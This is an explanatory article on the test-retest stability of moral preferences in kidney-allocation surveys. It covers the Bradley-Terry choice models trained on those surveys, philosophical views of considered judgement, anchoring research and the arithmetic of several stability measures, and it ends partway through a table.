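# The stability of moral preferences over two weeks and its effect on predictive models

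## What is being studied when people are asked the same moral question again?

The temporal stability of moral preferences is the extent to which people would give the same answer to a moral question if asked again days or weeks later. Psychologists routinely check the test-retest reliability of their questionnaires by giving the same people the same items twice and seeing how well the answers agree. The issue has recently come up in artificial intelligence research because some designers want software that helps with moral decisions, such as which patient gets an organ, to reflect what people think is right. They use surveys to find this out, and nearly always question each person only once.

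In "preference elicitation", researchers ask people to choose between options or rate them. They use the answers to train a model of what those people value, usually to predict choices they have not yet made. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as learning a person's utility function, a formula that assigns each option a number according to how much the person values it.

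A system's stakeholders are the people whose values it is meant to reflect. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) lists patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff as stakeholders in a kidney programme. The researchers acknowledge that the right mix isn't obvious, because medical training doesn't seem to help much in deciding how much weight to give a patient's having small children. In most of the experiments, the stakeholders are members of the public who signed up through survey websites and have no personal stake in the outcome.

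### Who should get the kidney

US surgeons performed 27,573 kidney transplants in 2025, and more than 90,000 people were still waiting for one, according to *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026), a release from the nonprofit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS). When a deceased donor's kidney becomes available, a computer filters and ranks people on the waiting list by medical compatibility and organ-specific criteria. The national transplant network, OPTN (2024), calls this a match run.

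More than one patient is often compatible with an available kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) treat the choice between patients as a moral one because the patient who gets the kidney typically gains decades of life, while the patient who doesn't keeps waiting, perhaps in worsening health, and may die.

Ties also arise in kidney exchanges, where patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with one another. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others each have type B and a donor of type A. The type A patient can swap with either of them. Either swap gives two people kidneys and leaves one without, so the number of transplants can't determine which swap to choose.

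So something else has to settle it, and people disagree about what that may be. Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as something that ought to count and 10 times as something that ought not to. The counts were 53 and 5 for health habits such as diet and drug use, 18 and 5 for dependents, and 9 and 4 for a criminal record. The low numbers for a criminal record may only mean that few people thought of it when the subject was health policy, and Freedman and colleagues suspect that more would have agreed if asked directly.

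Transplant officials have also consulted the public on such weightings. In January 2022 the network's kidney and pancreas committees released two online exercises on how to rank the factors in allocation (OPTN, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*, 2022). The exercises used the analytic hierarchy process, which turns judgements about the relative importance of criteria into numerical weights.

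### From choices to a model

Each question, or scenario, in the kidney surveys presents two invented patients, and the respondent chooses which of them should get the only available kidney. The pair below comes from *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), which describes each patient by eight features.

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 2 | 4 | −2 |
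| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Years on the waiting list | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| Weekly working hours after the transplant | 40 | 30 | +10 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Past serious crimes | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Weight | normal | underweight | one step |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 2% | 1% | +1 point |

Participants read a short definition of each feature beforehand. "Years of life gained", for instance, is how many more years a patient would live with the transplant than without it, so a patient who would live 7 years without it and 15 with it gains 8. "Crimes" means convictions for serious violence such as murder or robbery.

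Keswani and colleagues designed this pair to be hard, with four features favouring each patient. On the natural reading, A is ahead on waiting time, working hours, criminal record and weight, while B has more dependents, more to gain, no drinking history and a slightly lower risk of rejection. Other pairs are nearly trivial. In a sample question from the same researchers, one patient is ahead on seven features and tied on the eighth.

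The usual way to get from such choices to a model is one that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. A Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score and makes the probability of choosing one option depend on the difference between the two scores. In the kidney surveys a patient's score is a weighted sum of features. Writing $\beta_F$ for the weight a respondent places on feature $F$, and $A_F$ and $B_F$ for the two patients' values on it, the model is

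$$\ln \frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{choose } B)} = \sum_F \beta_F \,(A_F - B_F)$$

The formula uses only the differences between patients. A feature that is the same for all the patients therefore has no effect, and a drink counts the same whichever patient drank it.

Suppose a respondent cares about four of the eight features, with weights of 0.3 for each dependent, 0.1 for each year of life gained, 0.1 for each year of waiting and −0.8 for each crime. Patient A scores 0.6 for dependents, 1.0 for life years and 0.9 for waiting, for a total of 2.5. Patient B scores 1.2, 1.5 and 0.7 on the same features but loses 1.6 for two crimes, for a total of 1.8. With A ahead by 0.7, the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.7})$, or about 67%, that the respondent chooses A, so the model predicts A. If the weight on crime were halved, B's score would rise to 2.6, the probability of choosing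 A would fall to about 48%, and the model would predict B.

Researchers infer a person's weights from their choices using logistic regression, a statistical procedure that finds the weights under which those choices would have been most probable. A single choice is weak evidence because someone who picks A above may be severe about crime, care a great deal about time on the list, or hardly care about dependents. Choices between further pairs with different gaps rule out some of these explanations, so researchers draw most pairs at random and show each person about 60 of them in a session. They can also use more flexible methods, such as neural networks, which still predict a choice from the two patients' features but don't require the features to add up in this simple way.

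If the answers came from a large group, the 67% is naturally read as the share of the group that would choose A. If they all came from one person, the formula, taken literally, implies that this person would choose A about two times in three. We can't tell from a survey that shows each pair only once whether people really behave like that.

### What the weights are for

Freedman and colleagues applied the whole method, from survey to allocation. They kept the three most popular kinds of attribute from their first survey and gave each two values: 30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs, and 289 people recruited online judged every pair. Participants chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94.0% of the comparisons in which that patient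 appeared, and the 70-year-old who drank heavily and had had skin cancer in 6.4%.

To these 8,092 choices they fitted a Bradley-Terry model in its ratio form, where each profile $i$ has a positive score $p_i$ and

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

This is the earlier formula with the logarithm of $p$ in place of the weighted sum of features. Freedman and colleagues estimated the scores they went on to use separately for each of the eight profiles, rather than calculating them from weights on age, drinking and cancer. The top profile got a score of 1 by convention, and an otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission got 0.236. The model therefore predicts that about 81 respondents in 100 would choose the healthy patient over the one in remission.

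The scores then went into the software that picks the swaps in a kidney exchange. The program first finds the largest number of transplants that the pool of patients and donors allows, then chooses the solution with the highest total score among those that reach that number. The survey answers could therefore break ties but could not reduce the number of transplants in that round. Freedman and colleagues limited the scores to this role because they had not asked whether, for example, two patients of a favoured kind should come before three of another.

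In simulations of five years of daily matching, the ordinary and adapted programs each matched about 62% of pairs. Under the adapted program, though, patients with the top profile got a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one, and almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order changed very little. In a system like this, then, shifts in people's answers would matter mainly if they were large enough to reorder the profiles. Freedman and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and advised against using their weights in a real exchange.

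In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, a paper from the same project, Freedman (2020) objected that the adapted program always puts the top profile ahead of an otherwise identical patient who drinks heavily, even though some respondents had chosen the drinker. The paper therefore replaced the single set of scores with a distribution of possible weightings, drawing a new one for each pair that joined the pool.

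Zilberstein and colleagues object to asking people which of two patients should come first, arguing that this confuses means with ends. They would instead ask what the whole system should achieve, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or more equal access, and have an optimiser find the policy that achieves it. They have a point about what a survey of pairs can tell a policymaker. But their own method for heart allocation assumes that each person has one true set of weights, and treats answers that don't fit as errors of limited size. Even when people are asked about outcomes, their weights might be different the next week.

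### The assumption that the answer will keep

Everything above treats an answer as evidence of something that lasts longer than the survey. Boerstler and colleagues say that asking once is reasonable if people would answer the same questions the same way later, with all other relevant factors held constant. They imagine a doctor who says one day that a district's medical resources should go equally to all hospitals, and the next day that they should go wherever they treat the most patients, though nothing relevant has changed. An official who surveyed the doctor on only one of those days would think the doctor had a clear preference, but one who surveyed on both wouldn't know which policy the doctor favours, or whether the doctor favours either.

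Boerstler and colleagues observe that surveys of this sort almost always question each person only once, and Keswani and colleagues call one-time elicitation the standard approach. In the study by Freedman and colleagues, 289 people compared pairs of patients, judging each pair once in a single survey. Their answers may well have been stable over time, but asking once could not show whether they were.

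Repeated surveys check whether a respondent's moral preferences are stable. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a respondent who on Monday gives a kidney to a 33-year-old who has two drinks a day and one dependent, rather than to a 40-year-old who has three drinks a day and two dependents. If the respondent sees the same pair again on Wednesday and still chooses the 33-year-old, the preference is stable. Stability doesn't depend on whether the choice is right or whether anyone else would make it, so two people who disagree about every pair can both have perfectly stable preferences.

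Three studies linked to Duke University apply this test to kidney allocation. Sheraz and colleagues used answers that Duke's Moral AI group had collected over two weeks and asked whether information about people's consistency helps a model predict their choices. Boerstler and colleagues showed participants the same pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks and looked for reasons some answers changed. Keswani and colleagues followed more than 400 people through three to five sessions and examined how changing answers affect the models trained on them.

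## Why would an answer that lasts for days count as a considered value?

Sheraz and colleagues used choices sampled over two weeks to capture "deeply held views rather than fleeting judgments". People's moods, tiredness and attention differ from one day to the next, and any of these might affect how someone answers a hard question. A person's values are supposed to last longer than that. So if someone gives the same answer on several different days, it is more likely that something lasting, rather than a passing state, produced it.

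*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of experiments, concludes that some people's moral judgements do, in some cases, vary with factors that have no moral relevance.

Repeating a question could help distinguish lasting values from whims. Suppose half of a respondent's answers reflect lasting values and never change, while the other half are whims, as random as a coin toss each time. After one session, nobody can tell them apart. If an answer is the same in a second session, the chance that it reflects a lasting value rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because half of the whims will match by luck. If it is the same across six sessions, the chance is about 97%.

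This calculation depends on the assumption that passing influences change between sessions, but they may not. Someone who always does the survey after work may be tired every time. The calculation also includes only two sorts of answer, whims and lasting values, but people can also repeat an answer out of habit or prejudice, or because they remember what they said before, and six identical answers are no evidence against any of these explanations.

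### What philosophers want from stability

The idea that a moral judgement should last before anyone relies on it goes back at least to the political philosopher John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) sought a reasonable way to decide between competing interests. He proposed searching for principles that would reproduce the "considered judgments" of competent judges. His competent judges are fairly ordinary people who have normal intelligence, know the facts, keep an open mind and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. Their considered judgements are those they make under seven conditions that Rawls listed as favouring a right answer.

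| Condition on the judgement | Rawls's reason |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other | Fear gets in the way of justice |
| The judge does not stand to gain personally | So does partiality |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably a familiar one that is not especially difficult | People have had a chance to reflect on familiar problems |
| The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side | Without the facts, only luck produces a just decision |
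| The judge feels certain about it | Judgements that seem right to the people making them are more worth studying than confused ones |
| Competent judges decide similar cases the same way at other times and places | It is unreasonable to be confident in a judgement that competent people disagree about |
| The judge did not reach it by consciously applying an ethical principle | A judgement that already applies a principle is no honest test of that principle |

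Asking people the same question again tests part of the stability condition and none of the others. A kidney survey does meet some of the others, because respondents have nothing to fear or gain from choosing between invented patients. But Rawls would have excluded their answers because the patients are invented. Nobody argues either patient's case, and a respondent can make the same guess in every session without feeling certain about it.

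A repeated survey can't show that judgements meet even Rawls's stability condition, which requires them to agree between people as well as over time. If a third of competent judges decided one way, a third decided the other way and the rest said they didn't know, he would have called none of their judgements stable. The kidney researchers compare each person only with themselves, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a particular person values.

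The condition about principles raises a different problem. Someone who always picks the patient with more dependents will be extremely consistent whenever the patients differ on that feature, but Rawls would have excluded those answers because he wanted to use judgements to test principles. That reason doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to predict choices. Still, the researcher couldn't tell from the answers whether a person might have adopted the rule after long thought or merely to get through 60 questions quickly.

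*How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, a more recent paper by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), gives four reasons to care about stability. Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher at Duke, also co-wrote the paper by Sheraz and colleagues. One of the four reasons is that stability can test a theory in psychology. Many psychologists believe that moral values, such as honesty, anchor people's judgements across a wide range of situations. If they are right, people should at least judge an identical case the same way a week later. If people often don't, that is evidence against the theory.

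Ordinary people also seem to expect moral judgements, unlike tastes, to last. Nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who calls capital punishment immoral one day and denies it the next, without good reason, looks inconsistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments by Kreps and colleagues in which people thought leaders who had abandoned a moral stance were hypocritical and unworthy of support.

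Another of their reasons is methodological, and it bears most directly on preference elicitation. Psychologists sometimes use people's verdicts on moral dilemmas to infer, for instance, whether they are utilitarians. If a person would have given different verdicts a week later for no reason, the first verdicts are poor evidence of any lasting trait. The same goes for a model of someone's values fitted to a single session.

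The last reason is about truth. Moral philosophers often test their theories against verdicts on particular cases, much as scientists test theirs against data. If someone says that an act is wrong and later says that the same act in the same circumstances isn't wrong, the two verdicts can't both be correct. Without some independent way to tell which is mistaken, we have no good reason to trust either. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare this to a disagreement between two equally competent people. When both judgements come from the same person, it is hard to dismiss either as coming from a less competent judge, unless something is known to have distorted one of them.

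This argument seems right that people who contradict themselves have made at least one mistake, but consistent answers don't rule out mistakes, because people can make the same mistake twice. The argument also may not cover every change of answer in a kidney survey. Someone who gives the kidney to patient A on Monday and to patient B on Thursday has contradicted themselves only if they meant that the chosen patient had the stronger claim.

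### Stable answers that nobody has considered

Prejudice, for example, can make answers stable. A respondent with an unthinking dislike of heavy drinkers will probably still have it in two weeks, and will answer consistently because of it.

Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person puts it together while answering, out of whatever the question brings to mind, instead of recalling it from memory. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) argue that such preferences can become stable, so asking again may not reveal that someone made up the first answer on the spot.

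In their first experiment, they showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. The students knew they might actually have to buy something based on their answers. Although the digits had nothing to do with the keyboard's value, the fifth of the students with the highest numbers were willing to pay an average of $56 for it, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest.

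The students' answers were otherwise orderly. For example, more than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact figure. Something arbitrary settles the first decision, which then becomes a precedent for later ones. Someone who saw only the later answers would find them consistent and might well conclude that the preference had been settled all along.

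In a second experiment, they asked students how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Students who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for more than those who had first considered 10 cents, and the gap did not appear to narrow over nine rounds. But the experiment lasted only about 25 minutes, so it provides little evidence about what would happen over two weeks.

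In *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, Yoon and Fong (2019) looked at longer periods. They had 150 students draw a random price between $0 and $99, say whether they would buy various products at that price, and then state the most they would pay. Each extra dollar in the random price raised the stated amount by 24 cents. When the students came back four or eight weeks later, the effect was half as large. So a student who had drawn $80 would initially have offered about $14 more than one who had drawn $20, and about $7 more a month or two later. Most of the students could not correctly recall the number they had drawn, and the effect wasn't detectably stronger among those who could.

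Another of their experiments included people who saw no random price, and measured how far everyone's valuations moved over a week. The valuations of people who had started from a low random price moved about $4 less than those of people who had seen none. A middling price had a smaller effect in the same direction, and high prices didn't have this effect. So an arbitrary influence had made some people's answers more stable, and a researcher who kept only the steadiest answers would have favoured the ones it had affected.

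It isn't clear how strong such effects are in general. When Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment, they found an effect about half the original size, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. They called this a failure to replicate. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the new data were too noisy to rule out a large effect either. Maniadis later pooled 53 studies in *Anchoring in economics* and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, another meta-analysis, found large effects overall, but smaller effects, or none, when the starting number was random.

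The more important reservation for a kidney survey is that all of these experiments were about prices. The students' dollar figures were arbitrary, but their rankings of the products held up well, and a choice between two patients is closer to a ranking. The experiments show that an arbitrary answer can last for weeks, but they give little reason to think that choices between patients are arbitrary in the same way.

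Moral rankings can change, however, when researchers ask the question in a different form. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) studied sacrificial dilemmas, which are imaginary cases where someone kills one person to save others. Participants might compare a direct, violent killing that saves 100 people with an indirect killing that saves five. In a choice task, they say which act is more right. In a matching task, the researchers leave out one of the numbers and ask what it would have to be for the two acts to be equally right. A participant who says that the violent killing would have to save 40 people implies that it is more right if it saves 100.

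The two tasks should therefore give the same ranking, but often they don't. *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), a poster on the same project, describes an experiment in which 134 students attended two laboratory sessions about two weeks apart. In one session they chose between the acts or rated them, and in the other they did the matching task. They favoured the violent killing that saved more people in 53% of pairs when choosing or rating, and in 86% when matching.

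In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) found something similar with a question closer to kidney allocation. They asked 138 students which of two cancer programmes it would be more ethical to fund, one with a better survival rate or one that spared patients a painful symptom. Students favoured the better survival rate 44% of the time when choosing or rating, and 59% when matching. The two sessions were at least 13 days apart, partly so that students wouldn't remember their earlier answers.

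Some of these switches are presumably ordinary inconsistency, since the students did the two tasks on different days. But inconsistency alone would tend to produce about as many switches in one direction as in the other. Depending on the pair of programmes, 24% to 33% of answers switched towards survival in the matching task, and only 13% to 22% switched the other way.

Neither study put the same question to people twice in the same form, so neither measured how stable each kind of answer was. They do show that a person's answers can conflict when the form of the question changes, which repeating one form will miss. The kidney surveys use a choice question every time, so a respondent could choose patient A in every session and still imply that B should get the kidney when asked how many extra years of life would make the two claims equal.

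### Considered values behind unstable answers

A person can also change an answer because they have thought about it. Suppose a respondent turns down a heavy drinker on Monday, thinks during the week about whether alcohol dependence is an illness, and chooses the drinker on Thursday. The second answer is more considered, but the change lowers the respondent's stability score. The designer of a model must also decide which answer to follow. Rawls said that a reasonable person is always willing to reconsider an opinion in the light of new evidence and reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong likewise say that philosophers need worry only about changes that happen without a reason, although they found little sign that reasons explained most of the changes in their study.

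Indifference is probably a more common problem in surveys like these. If a respondent thinks two patients have equally strong claims, they may pick A one day and B another without changing their mind. Their view that the claims are equal may be stable and carefully thought out, but a forced choice gives them no way to express it, as Lemli and Landy note about their own choice task. The survey that Sheraz and colleagues drew on had a prototype "Flip a coin" button that might have helped, but the researchers didn't use it.

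The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, when one patient is only slightly ahead. The Bradley-Terry model assumes fixed weights for the respondent who has a 67% chance of choosing patient A. If we take the model literally and the two choices are independent, that respondent will still give different answers on two occasions about 44% of the time.

An answer that a person repeats on different days probably didn't depend on the mood or distraction of any one day, but the repetition doesn't prove that they have a considered view. To call the answer deeply held, a researcher would need other evidence, such as whether the person feels sure of it or would give the same answer to a differently worded question. A person whose answer changes may still have a considered view.

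## How is stability measured, and what does a stability score mean?

Researchers calculate stability scores from repeated answers in several ways, and the scores can differ a good deal. The same answers may be 86% stable on one measure and only 76% stable on another.

### Counting the dominant answer

The kidney studies mostly report response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated scenario that match the dominant answer, which is the one they give most often. If someone sees the same pair of patients $n$ times and gives the dominant answer $k$ times, then

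$$\text{response stability} = \frac{k}{n}$$

In Boerstler and colleagues' example, a participant who chooses one patient 8 times out of 10 is 80% stable. The score can't fall below 50%, because the more common of two answers must make up at least half. Keswani and colleagues use the same formula, although at one point they describe the score as the share of answers that deviate from the dominant one. They then average each person's scores over six repeated scenarios.

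Sheraz and colleagues divide the number of times a participant chose the "same patient" by the number of opportunities to choose that patient. They give 0.2 as an example stability value, which would be impossible if they counted dominant answers. They may have counted how often people repeated an earlier choice, but their definition leaves this unclear.

Although 50% is the lowest possible score, people who flip a coin for every answer will usually score higher, because coins often don't land evenly. If they see a pair twice, half of them will give the same answer both times and score 100%, and the other half will score 50%, for an average of 75%. For any even number of presentations, the coin-flipper's average score is one half plus half the probability of an exact tie:

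$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2^n}\binom{n}{n/2}$$

| Times the pair appears | Where this happens | Average score from coin flips | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A single retest | 75% | 1 in 2 |
| 6 | Three sessions in Keswani and colleagues | 66% | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | Five sessions in Keswani and colleagues, or ten in Boerstler and colleagues' first study | 62% | 1 in 512 |
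| 20 | Ten sessions in Boerstler and colleagues' second study | 59% | About 1 in 500,000 |

A score of 70% is much weaker evidence of stability after six presentations than after twenty. A participant who drops out early also has a higher floor (the score expected from random answers) than one who finishes the same study. Averaging over six scenarios makes a person's score less erratic but doesn't lower the floor, because chance can only raise each scenario's score above 50%.

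About one in nine people who answer by coin flip will score 80% or more on a pair that appears ten times. Sheraz and colleagues identified cut-offs of 0.63 in one dataset and 0.66 in another, above which participants showed a stable pattern of decisions. If those scores measure the share of dominant answers, the cut-offs would be only slightly above what coin flips produce on average over ten presentations.

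An average score also depends on which pairs the researchers chose to repeat. Keswani and colleagues tried out 17 pairs on 67 people and kept six that ranged from fairly easy to hard. In two pairs, seven features favour one patient and one favours the other. In two more, two features favour each patient and four are tied, and in the last two, four favour each patient. Someone who scores 100% on the two easy pairs and 70% on the other four averages 80%, but would average less if the researchers had repeated only hard pairs.

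Response stability also ignores the order of the answers. A person who chooses patient A eight times and then B twice scores 80%, as does a person who chooses B only in the second and seventh of ten sessions. The first may have changed their mind near the end, while the second looks more like someone who makes occasional mistakes.

### Comparing two occasions

The simplest alternative is two-occasion agreement, the share of questions that a person answers the same way in two sessions. If someone repeats 45 of 60 answers, their agreement is 75%.

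Suppose that a respondent chooses A with probability $p$ each time, independently of earlier answers. Two answers agree if both are A or both are B, so

$$P(\text{two answers agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

With $p = 0.86$, the respondent's response stability will be close to 86% over many presentations, but two of their answers will agree only about 76% of the time, because $0.86^2 + 0.14^2 \approx 0.76$. When Boerstler and colleagues or Keswani and colleagues report how often people changed their response, they mean the share of answers that differ from the dominant one, which is 14% here. A study that asked this respondent twice and counted changed answers would find about 24%. Both figures are correct, but comparing them directly would make the second study's participants seem far less stable only because the studies measure change differently.

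A group's average on one measure does not determine its average on the other. If everyone in a group has $p = 0.86$, average response stability is 86% and agreement is 76%. If instead 72% of the group always give the same answer and the other 28% choose at random between the two answers, both measures average 86% over many presentations. With the same average response stability, agreement can fall anywhere between 76% and 86%, depending on how instability is spread among people.

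### Correlation and chance

For answers on a scale, psychologists usually report a test-retest correlation. If $x_i$ is person $i$'s first rating and $y_i$ their second, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages, then the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation between the two sets of ratings runs from −1 to 1, and is high if the people who gave higher ratings than others the first time did so again the second time. Suppose four people rate an act 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a week later rate it 2, 3, 5 and 6. Everyone moved up by one point, so the correlation is 1 even though nobody gave the same rating twice.

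Psychologists often treat a correlation above 0.70 as adequate. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that this is only a convention, and that it's hard to say what a lower figure would imply about anyone's moral values. Their participants rated acts on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. They therefore counted several kinds of change as well:

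- A shift is any change of rating.
- A reversal is a shift from one side of the midpoint to the other.
- A rejection is a shift onto the midpoint, and an adoption is a shift away from it.

In one dilemma, the correlation was 0.72, which meets the conventional threshold, yet 48% of participants had changed their rating and 10% had reversed it. The reversals matter more than the correlation to someone who wants to know what a person thinks ought to be done.

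With a choice between two patients, some agreement will happen by chance, and more of it if nearly everyone prefers the same patient. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Writing $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows two invented pairs of patients that 100 people judged twice.

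| | Evenly split pair | Lopsided pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A both times | 40 | 80 |
| Chose B both times | 40 | 0 |
| Chose A, then B | 10 | 10 |
| Chose B, then A | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

On the lopsided pair, 90% of the answers in each session were for A, so two unrelated answers would match 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). All ten people who first chose B switched to A. Knowing a person's first answer therefore didn't help predict their second any better than knowing A's popularity. The test-retest correlation gives the same figures as kappa here because each patient's share of the answers was the same in both sessions.

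Despite the low kappa, most people may have felt sure of their answer, since 80 of the 100 chose A both times. Kappa and correlation are useful for checking whether a survey can distinguish between people. Plain agreement is a better guide to whether a particular person will repeat an answer, as long as the reader knows that easy questions raise it.

### Comparing models fitted to different sessions

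All of these measures require asking the same question twice, but most of the 60 pairs in a kidney session appear only once. Researchers can still use the pairs that appear once by fitting a separate model to each session and measuring model stability, which is how far the models agree.

Keswani and colleagues fit a logistic model to each participant's 60 choices in a session. They then take the models from two sessions, have both predict the same 10,000 randomly generated pairs, and apply the kappa formula to the predictions:

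$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the two models predict the same choice, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each model predicts A. If both models predict A every time, the formula would divide zero by zero, so a small adjustment sets the score to 1. If the models agree on 85% of pairs and each predicts A half the time, chance agreement is 50% and model stability is 0.70. Keswani and colleagues add up the scores for consecutive sessions to get one figure per person.

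Another measure, "model shift", is the sum of the squared changes in each feature's importance from one session to the next. It can differ from model stability because two models may rely on different features and still predict mostly the same choices.

Even a perfectly consistent person wouldn't get the maximum score for model stability, because each session has different random pairs and 60 choices are too few to determine anyone's weights exactly. To measure this effect, Boerstler and colleagues simulated respondents who always applied the same rules in the same order. They used plain agreement between models, without the correction for chance. In the simulation for their first study, the kidney goes to the patient with more dependents. If the patients tie, it goes to the one who drank less, then to the one with fewer crimes, and finally to the one who would gain more life.

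The simulated respondents always chose consistently, but models fitted to their separate sessions agreed on only 88% to 90% of pairs on average. So if a real person's models agree on 80% of pairs, only about 9 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement remain to be explained. Keswani and colleagues describe patients by eight features, whereas Boerstler and colleagues used four or five. With more weights to estimate from the same number of choices, a consistent respondent's models might agree even less often.

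Careless answers also reduce model stability. If someone's weights never change but they sometimes pick a patient by mistake, the mistakes will differ between sessions and so will the fitted models. Consistent with this, people in Keswani and colleagues' study with low response stability also tended to have low model stability (a rank correlation of 0.65).

### How long to wait

The time between sessions affects all of these scores. Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, warns that retests a day or a few days apart can make a test seem more reliable than it is, partly because people remember their answers. A gap of several months can make it seem less reliable than it is, since people may have changed.

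Two weeks between tests is a common compromise. By then most people will have forgotten their answers to dozens of similar questions, and few will have had a reason to revise a moral view. This is only a rule of thumb, and memorable questions may need a longer gap.

In a two-week study, a person's answers to the same question can be much less than two weeks apart. Boerstler and colleagues held sessions on five days a week for two weeks, so many were only a day apart. In Keswani and colleagues' study, the average gap between consecutive sessions was about 45 hours, and people who completed all five took a little over eight days. Keswani and colleagues, like Boerstler and colleagues in their second study, also showed each repeated pair twice within a session, and Keswani and colleagues' sessions lasted 22 minutes on average. Response stability gives answers from the same session as much weight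 as answers a week apart.

Shuffling makes it harder for people to recognise a pair and repeat an answer from memory. The kidney researchers randomly swapped the patients between left and right and changed the order of the features. They also scattered the six repeated pairs among dozens of others. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, whose sessions were 6 to 8 days apart, changed the names of the people in their dilemmas for the same reason. These precautions can't rule out memory altogether, especially when someone sees a pair with the same numbers up to twenty times.

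Shuffling also prevents people from getting a perfect stability score by always clicking on the left-hand patient, because it makes their answers look random. The same goes for people who pay attention only to whichever feature is at the top.

### Telling noise from change

With only two sessions, it's hard to know whether people gave different answers because they were careless or because they had changed their minds. More sessions can help, because agreement falls as the gap between sessions grows if people are changing their minds, but stays the same if their answers are only noisy. A respondent who always has an 86% chance of choosing A will agree with themselves about 76% of the time, whether the two answers are two days apart or twelve. Someone who never answers at random but has a 5% chance of changing their mind between one session and the next will agree with themselves 95% of the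 time in neighbouring sessions, but only 69% of the time between the first session and the tenth.

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise published a way to separate the two using three waves of the same question. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied it to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Heise's model treats each answer as a true score, meaning the person's actual view at the time, plus random error. Let $R$ be the reliability of the question, the share of the variation in answers that comes from true scores. Let $s_{12}$ and $s_{23}$ be the correlations between people's true scores in neighbouring waves. Then the correlations between their answers are

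$$r_{12} = R\,s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = R\,s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = R\,s_{12}\,s_{23}$$

Error lowers all three correlations by the same factor, $R$, however far apart the waves are. Change builds up, so it lowers the correlation between waves one and three twice. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

$$R = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

Suppose that answers in neighbouring waves correlate at 0.60, and answers in waves one and three at 0.54. The reliability is $0.60 \times 0.60 / 0.54$, or 0.67. Dividing each correlation by the reliability gives a true correlation of 0.90 between neighbouring waves and 0.81 between waves one and three. In this example, measurement error makes people's views look much less stable than they are.

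The correlation between the outer waves makes all the difference. Each row below has the same correlation of 0.60 between neighbouring waves.

| Correlation between answers in waves 1 and 3 | Reliability | True correlation between waves 1 and 3 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | All noise, no change |
| 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.81 | Mostly noise, some change |
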